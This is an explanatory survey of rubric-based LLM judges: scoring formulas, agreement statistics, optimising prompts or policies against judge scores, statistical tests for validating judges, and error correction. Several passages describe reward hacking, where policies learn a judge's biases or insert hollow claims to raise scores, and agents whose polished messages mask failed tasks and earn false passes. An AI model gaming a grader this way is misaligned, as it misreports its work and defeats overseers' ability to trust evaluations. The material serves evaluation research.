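# Rubric-based grading of open-ended AI outputs: checking automatic judges against people and optimising against their scores

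## What a rubric judge is and how its scores are used

Rubric-based grading scores AI outputs on tasks that have no single right answer. A language model, called the judge, reads an output together with a written list of criteria, called the rubric, and decides which criteria the output meets. A formula turns those decisions into a score. Developers use the score to compare systems and, increasingly, to improve them, by rewriting a system's instructions until the score rises or by training the model on the score directly. Papers also call the judge a verifier, a grader or an autograder.

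*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that search the web and write long reports, gives an example of a request that leaves almost everything open. Someone wants to change careers to something with strong future growth and asks what to consider. A good reply might recommend nursing or electrical work, or it might spend most of its length on how long the person can afford to retrain. An answer key works for a question with a single correct answer, such as which material has a given set of physical properties, but nobody can write a key that lists every acceptable reply to the career question.

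The older alternative is to compare the words of the reply with those of a reply that a person wrote. This fails even on short factual answers. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which mean the same thing in context but have a word overlap of 0%. On open questions, unrelated text also scores nearly as high as relevant text. In *RECOM* (2026), Krishnappa, Das and colleagues had five small open models answer 11,528 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit, and scored each answer by its best match among the human replies in the thread. The models scored between 21% and 23% on BLEU-1, which is roughly the share of an answer's words that also occur in the reference text. When the researchers paired each question with an answer to a different question, the score was about 17%, only about five points lower.

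Krishnappa and colleagues also tried three language-model judges. The judges' scores separated real answers from mismatched ones by two to three and a half standard deviations, but separated the five models only weakly. So a judge can be very good at detecting off-topic answers and still be little help in choosing between two systems.

### Judges, rubrics and criteria

The idea of a rubric comes from educational measurement. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define it for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. They say the criteria should be written in natural language, have a clear relation to each other, and be independent enough that a grader can check each one alone and get the same result twice.

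*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a real rubric for the question of how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. Applying the standard formula for the full dose, which comes to 780 milliequivalents, and recommending about 150 milliequivalents in those four hours each have the top weight of 5. Explaining why doctors start with a partial dose has weight 4, and showing the arithmetic has weight 3. Other items have lower weights, down to −1 for the "pitfall" of giving the full amount without mentioning the risk of overcorrection. A program that only searched for "150" would pass a lucky guess without any explanation.

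A judge can be used in several ways, only some of which need a rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes single-answer grading, where the judge reads one output and scores it, and pairwise comparison, where it reads two outputs to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparison can pick up differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. The order of the answers also affects the result. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict only 65% of the time. Single scores avoid the ordering problem but are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

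Criterion-by-criterion grading splits the job into small questions, usually answered yes or no. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for building judges, sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call so that a good impression on one point does not affect the verdict on the next. With twenty criteria and a panel of three judges, grading one output takes sixty calls. Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score takes far fewer. Gunjal and colleagues trained models both ways, and the overall score produced better results, though it does not show which criteria an answer lost points on.

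### Grading without seeing the outcome

Some tasks have a checkable outcome that the grader cannot practically check. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, a program checks whether an agent changed an airline booking correctly by comparing the final state of the database with the correct state. The result is called the environment reward. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, point out that running this check in a live business may be undesirable, since nobody should issue a real refund just to grade an agent. Their judge reads only what an observer would see: the agent's actions, the results its tools returned, the conversation and the final answer. They call this reward-free grading.

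The term "reward-free" describes only the grading step. Before that step, Quinn and colleagues revised their rubric against transcripts whose true outcomes they knew. They then froze it and applied it to new transcripts. A training algorithm can also use a reward-free judge's score afterwards as the reward it tries to increase, and in most work on rubrics this is the score's purpose.

Giving the judge a reference answer does take grading out of the reward-free category, and it can make a large difference. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It credited a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution, and in 3 of 20 with one. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed design. It scores a research agent mainly on whether judges find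 that its sources support its claims, but a wrong final answer sets the whole score to zero.

A reward-free judge risks crediting a failure that reads well. For example, an agent might confirm the customer's identity, explain its plan and sign off with a polished message even though the booking ended in an error. Quinn and colleagues call this a false pass. They argue that it matters more than a false fail, because it leads to shipping a broken agent, while a false fail leads only to a retry. That seems right for deployment, but the asymmetry is less obvious in training, where failing a good answer also pushes the model in the wrong direction.

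### From verdicts to a score

Suppose the rubric for the career question has four criteria. The reply should take account of the person's skills and savings (weight 5), support its claims about growth with employment figures (weight 3), and suggest a cheap way to try the work before committing (weight 2). The remaining criterion describes a fault: the reply guarantees an income (weight −4). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formula:

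score = (weights of the positive criteria met + absolute weights of the faults avoided) ÷ (sum of the absolute weights of all criteria)

The denominator is 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. A reply that covers skills and savings and suggests a trial, but gives no employment figures and doesn't guarantee an income, scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14 = 11/14, or about 0.79. If the same reply also guaranteed an income, its score would drop to 7/14, or 0.5.

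Sharma and colleagues instead subtract the penalties and divide by the positive weights only, which gives the same two replies 7/10 and 3/10. Rao and Callison-Burch do the same but limit the result to between 0 and 1. A blank page avoids the penalty for guaranteeing income, so it scores 4/14 under the formula in Mahmoud and colleagues but 0 under the one in Sharma and colleagues. A score of 0.6 may therefore describe quite different work in different papers.

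Negative weights are also easy to get backwards. Gunjal and colleagues phrase their pitfall items as things the response avoids, and in training they gave these items a positive weight of 0.9, against 1.0 for essential items. Yet a sample rubric in the same paper gives a weight of −1 to an item that begins "The answer must not". Under the formula above, an answer would lose points for satisfying that item.

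### Agreement beyond chance

Whether to trust a judge depends first on how often it agrees with people, but the simple percentage of matching grades is a misleading measure of this. Suppose a person and a judge both grade 100 answers. The person passes 10 and the judge passes 15, including 5 that the person also passes. They disagree on the 5 that only the person passes and the 10 that only the judge passes, and they both fail the other 80, so they agree on 85 answers. A judge that failed every answer would agree with the person more often, on 90 answers.

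Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each kept to their own pass rate. Chance would have both pass an answer 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of the time and both fail it 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the time, for a total of 78%. Kappa is the agreement above chance as a share of the most there could be:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the judge that fails every answer scores 0. In the example, the judge passed fifteen answers, ten of which the person had failed. The kappa of 0.32 reflects this much better than the 85% agreement rate does.

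The choice of judge can also affect real results. Rao and Callison-Burch had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade reports from three commercial research agents on 931 criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. These figures measure agreement between the two judges, not agreement with people. Both judges ranked Google's agent above OpenAI's, but the gap was statistically significant under Claude and could easily have been noise under Gemini.

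### Two ways to improve a system with the score

Researchers call the thing under improvement the policy, meaning the model or the model together with its prompt. One way to improve it leaves the model alone and rewrites the prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, do this by what they call reflective prompt evolution. They begin with a plain prompt and two sets of tasks, one for feedback and a validation set for choosing among prompts. Then a loop runs:

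1. GEPA picks a prompt from the pool of candidates. It draws more often on prompts that hold the top score on many individual validation tasks, even if their average is unremarkable, which keeps the search from settling too early on one approach.
2. The system runs with that prompt on a few feedback tasks. The grader returns a score and also a written explanation, for example the list of criteria that the output failed.
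3. A language model reads the prompt, the record of what the system did, the score and the explanation. It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. The system runs again on the same few tasks with the new prompt. If the score went up, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA grades it on the full validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation set. Prompts can grow much longer during optimisation. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, a one-line instruction to write a search query became a page of advice with a sample query. Across six tasks, GEPA beat reinforcement learning by 6% on average with up to 35 times fewer runs. Most of those tasks had checkable answers, though, so the result is weak evidence about how the two methods compare when a rubric judge does the grading.

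The reinforcement learning method in that comparison was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which changes the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics and scored answers with a learned reward model, which Gunjal and colleagues replaced with a rubric judge. The model writes a group of answers to the same request, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in the work of Gunjal and colleagues, and each answer gets a score. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative one. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual.

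If four replies to the career question score 11/14, 7/14, 7/14 and 3/14, the average is 7/14 and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The model learns from the best and worst replies, but not from the two in the middle. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's value is only relative to the other answers to the same request, which is why people often run GRPO with many samples per request.

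If the judge scores all sixteen answers too high by the same amount, the error cancels out. The choice between the two scoring formulas above doesn't affect the advantages either, unless extreme scores are cut off, because for any one request each formula is a stretched and shifted version of the other. Errors do damage when they vary within the group. If the judge favours long answers or a confident tone, the longer and more confident answers get the positive advantages, and training produces more of them. GEPA has a similar problem, and its rewriting model can also read the judge's reasons and target them.

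Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained an assistant to be less harmful using a short written list of principles in place of human labels for harm. G-Eval, from 2023, prompts a strong model with hand-written criteria and has it reason through a scoring form, as Quinn and colleagues describe it. MT-Bench, from the same year, is a set of 80 multi-turn questions on which Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Chen and colleagues describe the rubrics of this period as tools for evaluation more than targets for optimisation, which fits G-Eval and MT-Bench better than *Constitutional AI*, whose principles shaped the training. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics specific to each request as the reward itself. They reported a relative gain of up to 31% over training on plain 1-to-10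 scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians.

### Held-out tasks and independent judges

In that experiment GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training scores and graded the final test. The test conversations were separate from the training questions, so the gain did not come from memorising particular cases. But if GPT-4o-mini overrates some style of answer, the policy could have learned that style, and the same bias would then have raised its test score. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this problem on the science side by also using a multiple-choice test with an answer key, where accuracy rose by as much as 7% in relative terms. That result is reassuring about the science questions, but less so about open-ended medical advice.

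Held-out tasks and an independent judge guard against different problems. Held-out tasks play no part in optimisation or selection, so a gain that also appears on them isn't specific to the questions the optimiser saw. GEPA's validation set is not held out in this sense, because GEPA uses validation scores to choose the winning prompt, and the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Lumer and colleagues separated their tasks more strictly than most, because a prompt optimiser can copy the answers to its training questions straight into the prompt. They divided the tasks by topic, with 24 for feedback, 24 for validation and 500 for the test, and no two sets shared a source article.

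When an independent judge grades the same outputs with the same rubric and formula, only the grader changes. If the gain is larger under the training judge than under the independent one, the difference comes from the judges. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models from different companies as the independent judge and took their unanimous verdict as the reference, but stressed that the panel is a stronger grader that can still be wrong. Lumer and colleagues, whose agent, prompt writer and judges all came from OpenAI, checked their result with a judge from another model family.

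Testing on held-out tasks and scoring with an independent judge can't replace each other. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak training judge's score kept rising on test requests the policy had never trained on, while the panel's score levelled off. Held-out tasks alone would have made this look like a real improvement. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, which *Rubrics as Rewards* had used in both training and evaluation (Gunjal is an author of both papers). Conversely, an independent judge that looks only at the training questions will approve a prompt stuffed with their answers, because the answers are correct.

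A study that uses new tasks and a judge from another company can still miss a fault in the rubric. If no criterion penalises padding, even a flawless judge won't mark an answer down for it. To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues also had strong judges assess the answers without a rubric.

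## Statistical tests of whether a judge can replace a human grader

A judge's rate of agreement with human graders means little unless we know how often the graders agree with each other. Suppose three people grade every answer pass or fail, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority vote is right on about 90% of answers. A fourth such grader would match that vote only 74% of the time, and even a judge that never made a mistake would match it only 90% of the time. A judge that matches the majority on 74% of answers is therefore doing as well as a person on this task, but that rate would be poor on a task where people hardly ever disagree. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for the difficulty of the task, so it doesn't solve this problem.

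The majority label also hides how close the vote was. An answer that all three graders passed gets the same label as one that two passed and one failed, so a judge that agrees with the lone dissenter loses as much credit as one that disagrees with all three.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a test that keeps the individual labels. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to data where different people grade different answers. Both tests check whether the judge would be about as good as one more grader of the kind already used, and give a yes-or-no result.

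### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, needs at least three human graders, whom the papers call annotators, and usually 50 to 100 items. It has five steps:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, work out what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person left out. If the labels are numerical scores, measure the distance from the others' scores instead.
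2. Give the judge a point for every item where it is at least as close to the others as the person is. Give the person a point for every item where the person is at least as close as the judge. On a tie, both get a point. Dividing by the number of items gives two shares, ρ(judge) and ρ(person).
3. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether ρ(judge) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε. The allowance ε (epsilon) lets the judge be slightly worse than the person, in return for being cheaper and faster.
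4. Repeat this for every annotator, then correct for having run several tests. The correction is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which suits tests that depend on each other. These do, since each annotator is part of the comparison group when someone else is left out.
5. Compute the winning rate ω (omega), the share of annotators whom the judge beats. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Leaving each grader out of the majority they are compared with matters because their own vote would otherwise count towards it. In the example above, each of the three graders matches the full majority 84% of the time, while an equally good outsider matches it 74% of the time. Without this step, a judge as good as the graders would look worse than them.

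Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts, since experts cost the most. The test is therefore most lenient on tasks that need expertise, where mistakes are often the most serious. They accept other values if the researcher can justify them, and they list the seriousness of mistakes as one possible reason.

### A worked example

One criterion for the career question is that the reply should take account of the person's skills and savings. Three crowd workers, Ana, Ben and Carla, each mark 100 replies as meeting the criterion or not, and so does the judge.

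With yes-or-no labels and three people, most comparisons between the judge and a person end in a tie. One of them wins only when the other disagrees with everyone else. The judge disagrees with all three people on 8 replies, which count against it whoever is left out. Ana disagrees with everyone else on 12 replies, which count for the judge in the comparison with her. Ben does so on 9 replies and Carla on 3, and these count for the judge in the comparisons with them.

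| Person left out | Judge closer | Person closer | Tie | ρ(judge) | ρ(person) | p-value | Limit after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 8 | 80 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Ben | 9 | 8 | 83 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| Carla | 3 | 8 | 89 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.066 | 0.027 |

For Ben, ρ(person) − ρ(judge) is −0.01. Subtracting the allowance of 0.1 gives −0.11, and dividing by the standard error of 0.041 gives t ≈ −2.7, for a p-value of about 0.005. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a stricter limit for the smaller ones. Ana's and Ben's fall within their limits and Carla's doesn't, so the judge beats two of the three people and passes with a winning rate of 0.67.

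The judge passes only because of the allowance, ε. If ε were zero, none of the three differences would be significant and the winning rate would be 0.

A judge can also pass without any allowance. For *LEXAM*, a benchmark built from Swiss law exams, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) had three legal experts score 50 answers from 0 to 10. The experts' scores differed by 1.95 points on average. The judge's score was the lowest of three models' scores. Each expert was left out in turn, and the judge was closer than that expert to the other two on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. The judge's advantage was significant in all three comparisons with ε at zero.

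Fan and colleagues helped this judge by building its prompt around model answers that professors had written, which gave it a reference to grade against. The numerical scale probably helped too. Calderon and colleagues prove that on such a scale the ideal judge gives the average of everyone's scores. A judge that avoids extremes can therefore beat experts who are each a bit too harsh or too lenient, even if it understands the law less well than they do. Fan and colleagues also used the test to find suitable judges among several models and combinations, so the winner's result may partly reflect luck.

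### What ten datasets showed

Calderon and colleagues ran the alt-test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Whether a model passed didn't depend on its raw accuracy alone. In one dataset, crowd workers sorted word pairs such as "shark" and "sharp" into 16 types of relation, and any two workers agreed only a third of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority on 38% of these items and narrowly passed. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two conversations, it failed despite matching the majority on 68% of items.

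No model passed the alt-test on MT-Bench with any prompt, although Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people there about as often as people agreed with each other. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because failing the test means only that the data didn't establish that the judge was good enough. Most of these MT-Bench items had labels from just two people, so leaving one out left only one person to compare with.

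On each of the other nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. Including four worked examples in the prompt helped nearly all the models. On SummEval, where experts scored summaries, only two models passed, and only when the prompt included such examples.

In the dataset closest to rubric grading, experts answer ten questions about replies to queer teenagers asking for support. Five of the six models passed on whether a reply was sensitive, but none passed on whether it was complete or on whether it gave accurate information and relevant resources. A judge's overall result is therefore weak evidence about any one criterion, and each criterion needs its own test. With 20 criteria and three annotators, that means 60 comparisons. When a judge has to work in several domains, Calderon and colleagues advise correcting for multiple comparisons across all of them together.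 Doing the same across criteria would make each test harder to pass.

Criteria that nearly every answer meets cause a different problem. The experts gave 89% of the SummEval summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model, gave the top score 97% of the time and beat all three experts, though its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with theirs. A judge that gave every summary the top score would also pass, because it would tie with the experts on most items. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, which would remove this advantage.

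The size of the allowance, ε, can also decide the outcome. In a comparison of four of the models across values of ε, all four failed on all but one dataset when ε was below 0.05, and nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3. A reported pass is hard to interpret without the value of ε and a measure of how well the human annotators agreed with each other. Weak annotators are easy to beat, so a researcher could get a pass by hiring careless ones.

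### Testing without a fixed panel

The alt-test requires a record of who gave each label, and each person must have graded many of the same items. Large grading projects often can't meet these conditions. In one dataset on how persuasive arguments are, no annotator graded more than two items. Of the 20 datasets that Omar and colleagues collected, 11 didn't meet the requirements of the earlier tests.

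Their AltRA-Test never looks at who gave a label. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works for more than two graders and for ordered scales. Then it repeats the following, 300 times in their experiments on real data:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the items, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels. Compute the agreement across all these human panels, R(human).
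3. In each panel, replace one randomly chosen human label with the judge's. Compute the agreement again, R(mixed).
4. Compute the adjusted gap, R(mixed) − R(human) + margin.

The judge passes if the gap is above zero in at least about 95% of the rounds. In general the margin is

margin = c × (k₀ ÷ k) × (1 − R(human))

where k is the number of labels in a panel and k₀ is the panel size for which the researchers set c. The middle factor is there because replacing one label in ten changes agreement less than replacing one in three. With panels of three and the recommended c of 0.1, the margin is simply a tenth of the human disagreement. On SummEval the human agreement is 0.60, so the margin is 0.04 and the mixed panels can drop to about 0.56. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the agreement to 0.65 and passed, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.54 and failed.

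Agreement is only a stand-in for accuracy, so Omar and colleagues also simulated graders whose error rates they controlled. With 200 items, judges that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed about 1% of the time. With 100 items, the pass rate for the more accurate judges fell to 88%. Yes-or-no labels, which most rubrics use, were the hardest case, with only 82% of the more accurate judges passing even with 200 items. A rubric judge may therefore need more than the 100 or so items the paper generally recommends.

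### How often real judges pass

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 judges on the 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. They tested each judge only on the datasets it could process, which gave 201 pairs of judge and dataset. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, the judge passed in 71 pairs (35%). With the best prompt for each pair, it passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat generous because a judge had up to five attempts on the same items and any success counted as a pass.

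The task mattered more than the model or the prompt. All 11 text judges passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews. None passed on the persuasiveness of arguments, the severity of hate speech or the intensity of loneliness. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of its 20 datasets with at least one prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, no more than Gemma 3 12B, a far smaller open model. Optimising the prompt with GEPA, which the researchers tried only on open models, didn't help, as those models passed in 18.8% of pairs with GEPA and 19.8% with the default prompt.

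In 49 of the 71 default passes, the judge's label raised the panel's agreement. Judges that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 of them.

The test's verdicts can be checked on one image dataset that has known correct labels. People were right on 94% of its items. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This strongly supports the test, but only on a task with clear right answers, and nobody has such labels for the quality of career advice.

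The two tests disagreed in 26 of 94 cases on the nine datasets where both could be run. On a dataset about irony, nine judges passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. On one about the safety of chatbot conversations, four passed the AltRA-Test and nine passed the alt-test. The AltRA-Test made fewer mistakes in the simulations, but there is no way to tell which test was right in these cases from real data. A judge's pass therefore applies only to the test and margin used.

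Neither test is much use when human graders barely agree. The margin in the AltRA-Test grows with human disagreement, and when agreement is near zero, the human labels are close to random. In simulations, a judge that gave random labels never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% of runs when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the AltRA-Test when human agreement is below 0.2.

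Five of their own datasets fall below this floor, all of them ratings of generated images, video, speech or web pages. One contains ratings of synthetic speech, with a human agreement of 0.05. All seven judges passed on it with their best prompts in the comparison with the alt-test. Passes like these count towards the 95 but provide almost no information about the judges. People also most want judges for these kinds of output.

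### Disagreement that isn't error

Both tests treat agreement among annotators as signal and disagreement as noise. But two careful people can read a criterion differently without either being wrong. Suppose a reply to the career question suggests a six-week evening course, and the criterion asks for "a cheap way to try the work". Two graders might agree that both "yes" and "no" are defensible, but one might choose "yes" and the other "no". The data would then record a disagreement even though the graders hold the same view.

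*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) describes such a task as underspecified and compares two ways of collecting labels. Forced choice makes a grader pick one option, while a response set lets the grader mark every reasonable one. On underspecified tasks, forced choice captures less information. Another fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. This looks useful for rubric grading because it separates vague criteria, which need rewriting, from hard ones.

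Omar and colleagues reply that it depends on what the labels are for. Training or scoring a model usually needs one target per item, so the relevant part of the labels is the part people share. For studies of disagreement, they offer a stricter version of the AltRA-Test that also fails a judge that makes the panel agree too much. This version needs far more data. Even with 300 items, only 52% of simulated judges that were exactly as accurate as the people passed it.

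Judges can also rate the same response differently from one run to the next. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate each response ten times, with some randomness in the sampling, and at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent rating for that response. The AltRA-Test uses a single judge label per item, so a judge close to the pass threshold could pass on one run and fail on the next.

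### Groups that the pool outvotes

When groups of annotators disagree with each other, a judge can pass overall while misrepresenting a smaller group. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators with different views. A judge that followed the large group usually passed, sometimes when it was less accurate than the human annotators. When one group dominated the pool, a judge that faithfully followed the small group rarely passed.

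The conversation-safety dataset shows the same problem with real people. Its 123 annotators fall into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed with the whole pool, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx annotators, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in two more groups. These failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per judge, some could be due to chance. Human agreement in the whole pool was also only 0.20, at the recommended minimum. But because three judges failed in the same group, the result is worth following up with more annotators.

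The obvious remedy is to run the test separately in each group, but this requires at least three labels per item from every group, and the more groups there are, the less likely a judge is to pass in all of them. For tasks such as spotting hate speech, where a single sensitive annotator may notice what the majority misses, Calderon and colleagues suggest the less demanding option of giving more weight to such annotators, or to items that even one person flagged. Someone still has to decide whose view deserves the extra weight, which can't be determined by a statistical test.

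### When the annotators are wrong

A judge that matches typical annotators is only as good as they are. If people and the judge both prefer a confident tone, their shared mistake counts as agreement, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect such errors. The same problem can arise when grading agents' transcripts. If a polished final message persuades human readers that a failed airline booking succeeded, a judge that makes the same mistake will look like an excellent replacement.

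A judge can also do worse on these tests by giving the right answer when most human graders are wrong. Under the alt-test, a judge scores best on pass-or-fail labels by predicting the graders' majority vote, whether or not it is correct. In simulations where the people, but not the judges, tended towards a particular wrong answer, 91% of better judges passed the AltRA-Test, compared with 98% in the basic set-up.

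The best defence is to use better annotators. Calderon and colleagues recommend experts wherever possible. If only one expert is available, researchers can use their test to compare how closely the judge and a non-expert match the expert's labels, though weak non-experts would again make the judge look good. Where true outcomes exist, they can replace the human labels. For an agent that books flights, the state of the database is a better standard than human labels, however many people provide them.

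### Outputs from before optimisation

Both tests measure the judge's performance on a sample of outputs, which researchers usually collect before anyone optimises against the judge. Suppose the judge passes any reply that claims to have "carefully considered your finances", whether or not it did. If two replies in a sample of 100 contain this claim, the mistake barely affects the winning rate or the panel's agreement. But if training then rewards the claim until it appears in half of all replies, the judge will be wrong far more often than in the test.

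The AltRA-Test also replaces only one label in three, while in training the judge usually replaces all the human graders. People's individual quirks partly cancel out across a panel, but a judge has the same quirks on every item, so a policy can learn them. Repeating the test on fresh outputs from the optimised policy would address the change in outputs, but would require another round of human grading.

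Passing the test doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes are mostly false passes or false fails, even on outputs like those in the sample. Finding out requires separate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

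## Correcting scores for the judge's errors

A judge's sensitivity is the share of outputs it passes among those that human graders consider good, and its specificity is the share it fails among those they consider bad. Anyone who knows both rates can correct the judge's pass rate for its errors. Because the human grades are the standard, no correction can remove mistakes that the graders and the judge share.

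### Why the raw pass rate is biased

Call the true share of good outputs θ (theta). The judge's pass rate, p, is made up of the good outputs it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. When half of a system's outputs are good, this judge passes 45% + 15% = 60% of them. It passes 42% when the true rate is 20%, and 84% when the true rate is 90%. The two kinds of error cancel out only at a true rate of 75%, so the judge scores systems below that rate too high and systems above it too low.

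The errors also compress differences. A system with a true rate of 90% is 70 points better than one with a true rate of 20%, but the judge's scores put them only 42 points apart. Rearranging the equation shows why:

p = (1 − specificity) + J × θ, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. The judge in the example has a J of 0.6, so every measured difference is 60% of the true one.

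Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that the best judge for comparing models is the one with the highest J, which here is the share of violations it catches minus the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. They describe two judges that checked 1,000 responses for safety violations, which 8.3% of the responses contained. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and the second caught 57%, but the second raised fewer false alarms. Because nearly all the responses were harmless, the second judge had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%. The first had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, and would show differences between models more clearly. This argument assumes that a judge has the same error rates on every model.

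### Two corrections

Solving the first equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ J

For the example judge and a raw score of 0.60, the corrected score is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 0.50, which is the true rate. In practice, the sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a calibration set of outputs that both people and the judge have graded.

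The correction is unreliable when J is small, because dividing by J magnifies errors. A chance error of three points in the raw score becomes an error of five points in the corrected score when J is 0.6, and thirty points when J is 0.1. Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity grow in the same way. When J is zero, the correction has no solution because the verdicts contain no information about quality.

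Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the two error rates. It subtracts the judge's average error on the calibration set from the raw score:

θ = p − (judge's pass rate on the calibration set − people's pass rate on the calibration set)

If the judge passes 60% of the calibration outputs and people pass 50%, the correction is ten points. PPI also works directly on a rubric's overall score, using the average difference between the judge's scores and people's. With Rogan–Gladen, a researcher would have to correct each yes-or-no criterion and then combine the results.

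A refinement called PPI++ starts from the pass rate people gave on the calibration set. It adds a fraction, λ, of the difference between the judge's pass rate on the new outputs and on the calibration set. When λ is 1, this is ordinary PPI, and when λ is 0, the judge's scores have no effect. PPI++ sets λ to minimise the estimate's variance, so a poor judge gets little weight.

### How wide the intervals should be

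Lee and colleagues advise researchers to report the corrected score with a confidence interval that covers both sources of uncertainty, the outputs being scored and the calibration set. For Rogan–Gladen, the approximate variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] ÷ J²

where n is the number of outputs that only the judge grades, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good outputs in the calibration set. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. To make it reliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind the sensitivity and the specificity, and about two of each to the counts behind p. They also shift the centre slightly. In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration outputs, these intervals contained the true value about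 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did.

The following illustration uses the same judge and sample sizes, with half of the outputs truly good and the small-sample adjustments left out.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 0.60 | ±0.03 |
| People's 200 labels alone | 0.50 | ±0.07 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.50 | ±0.10 |
| PPI | 0.50 | ±0.07 |
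| PPI++ | 0.50 | ±0.06 |

The raw score has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true value. Rogan–Gladen is right on average, but using the 200 human labels alone would be better. Having the judge grade a million more outputs would only narrow the Rogan–Gladen margin to ±0.09, because most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

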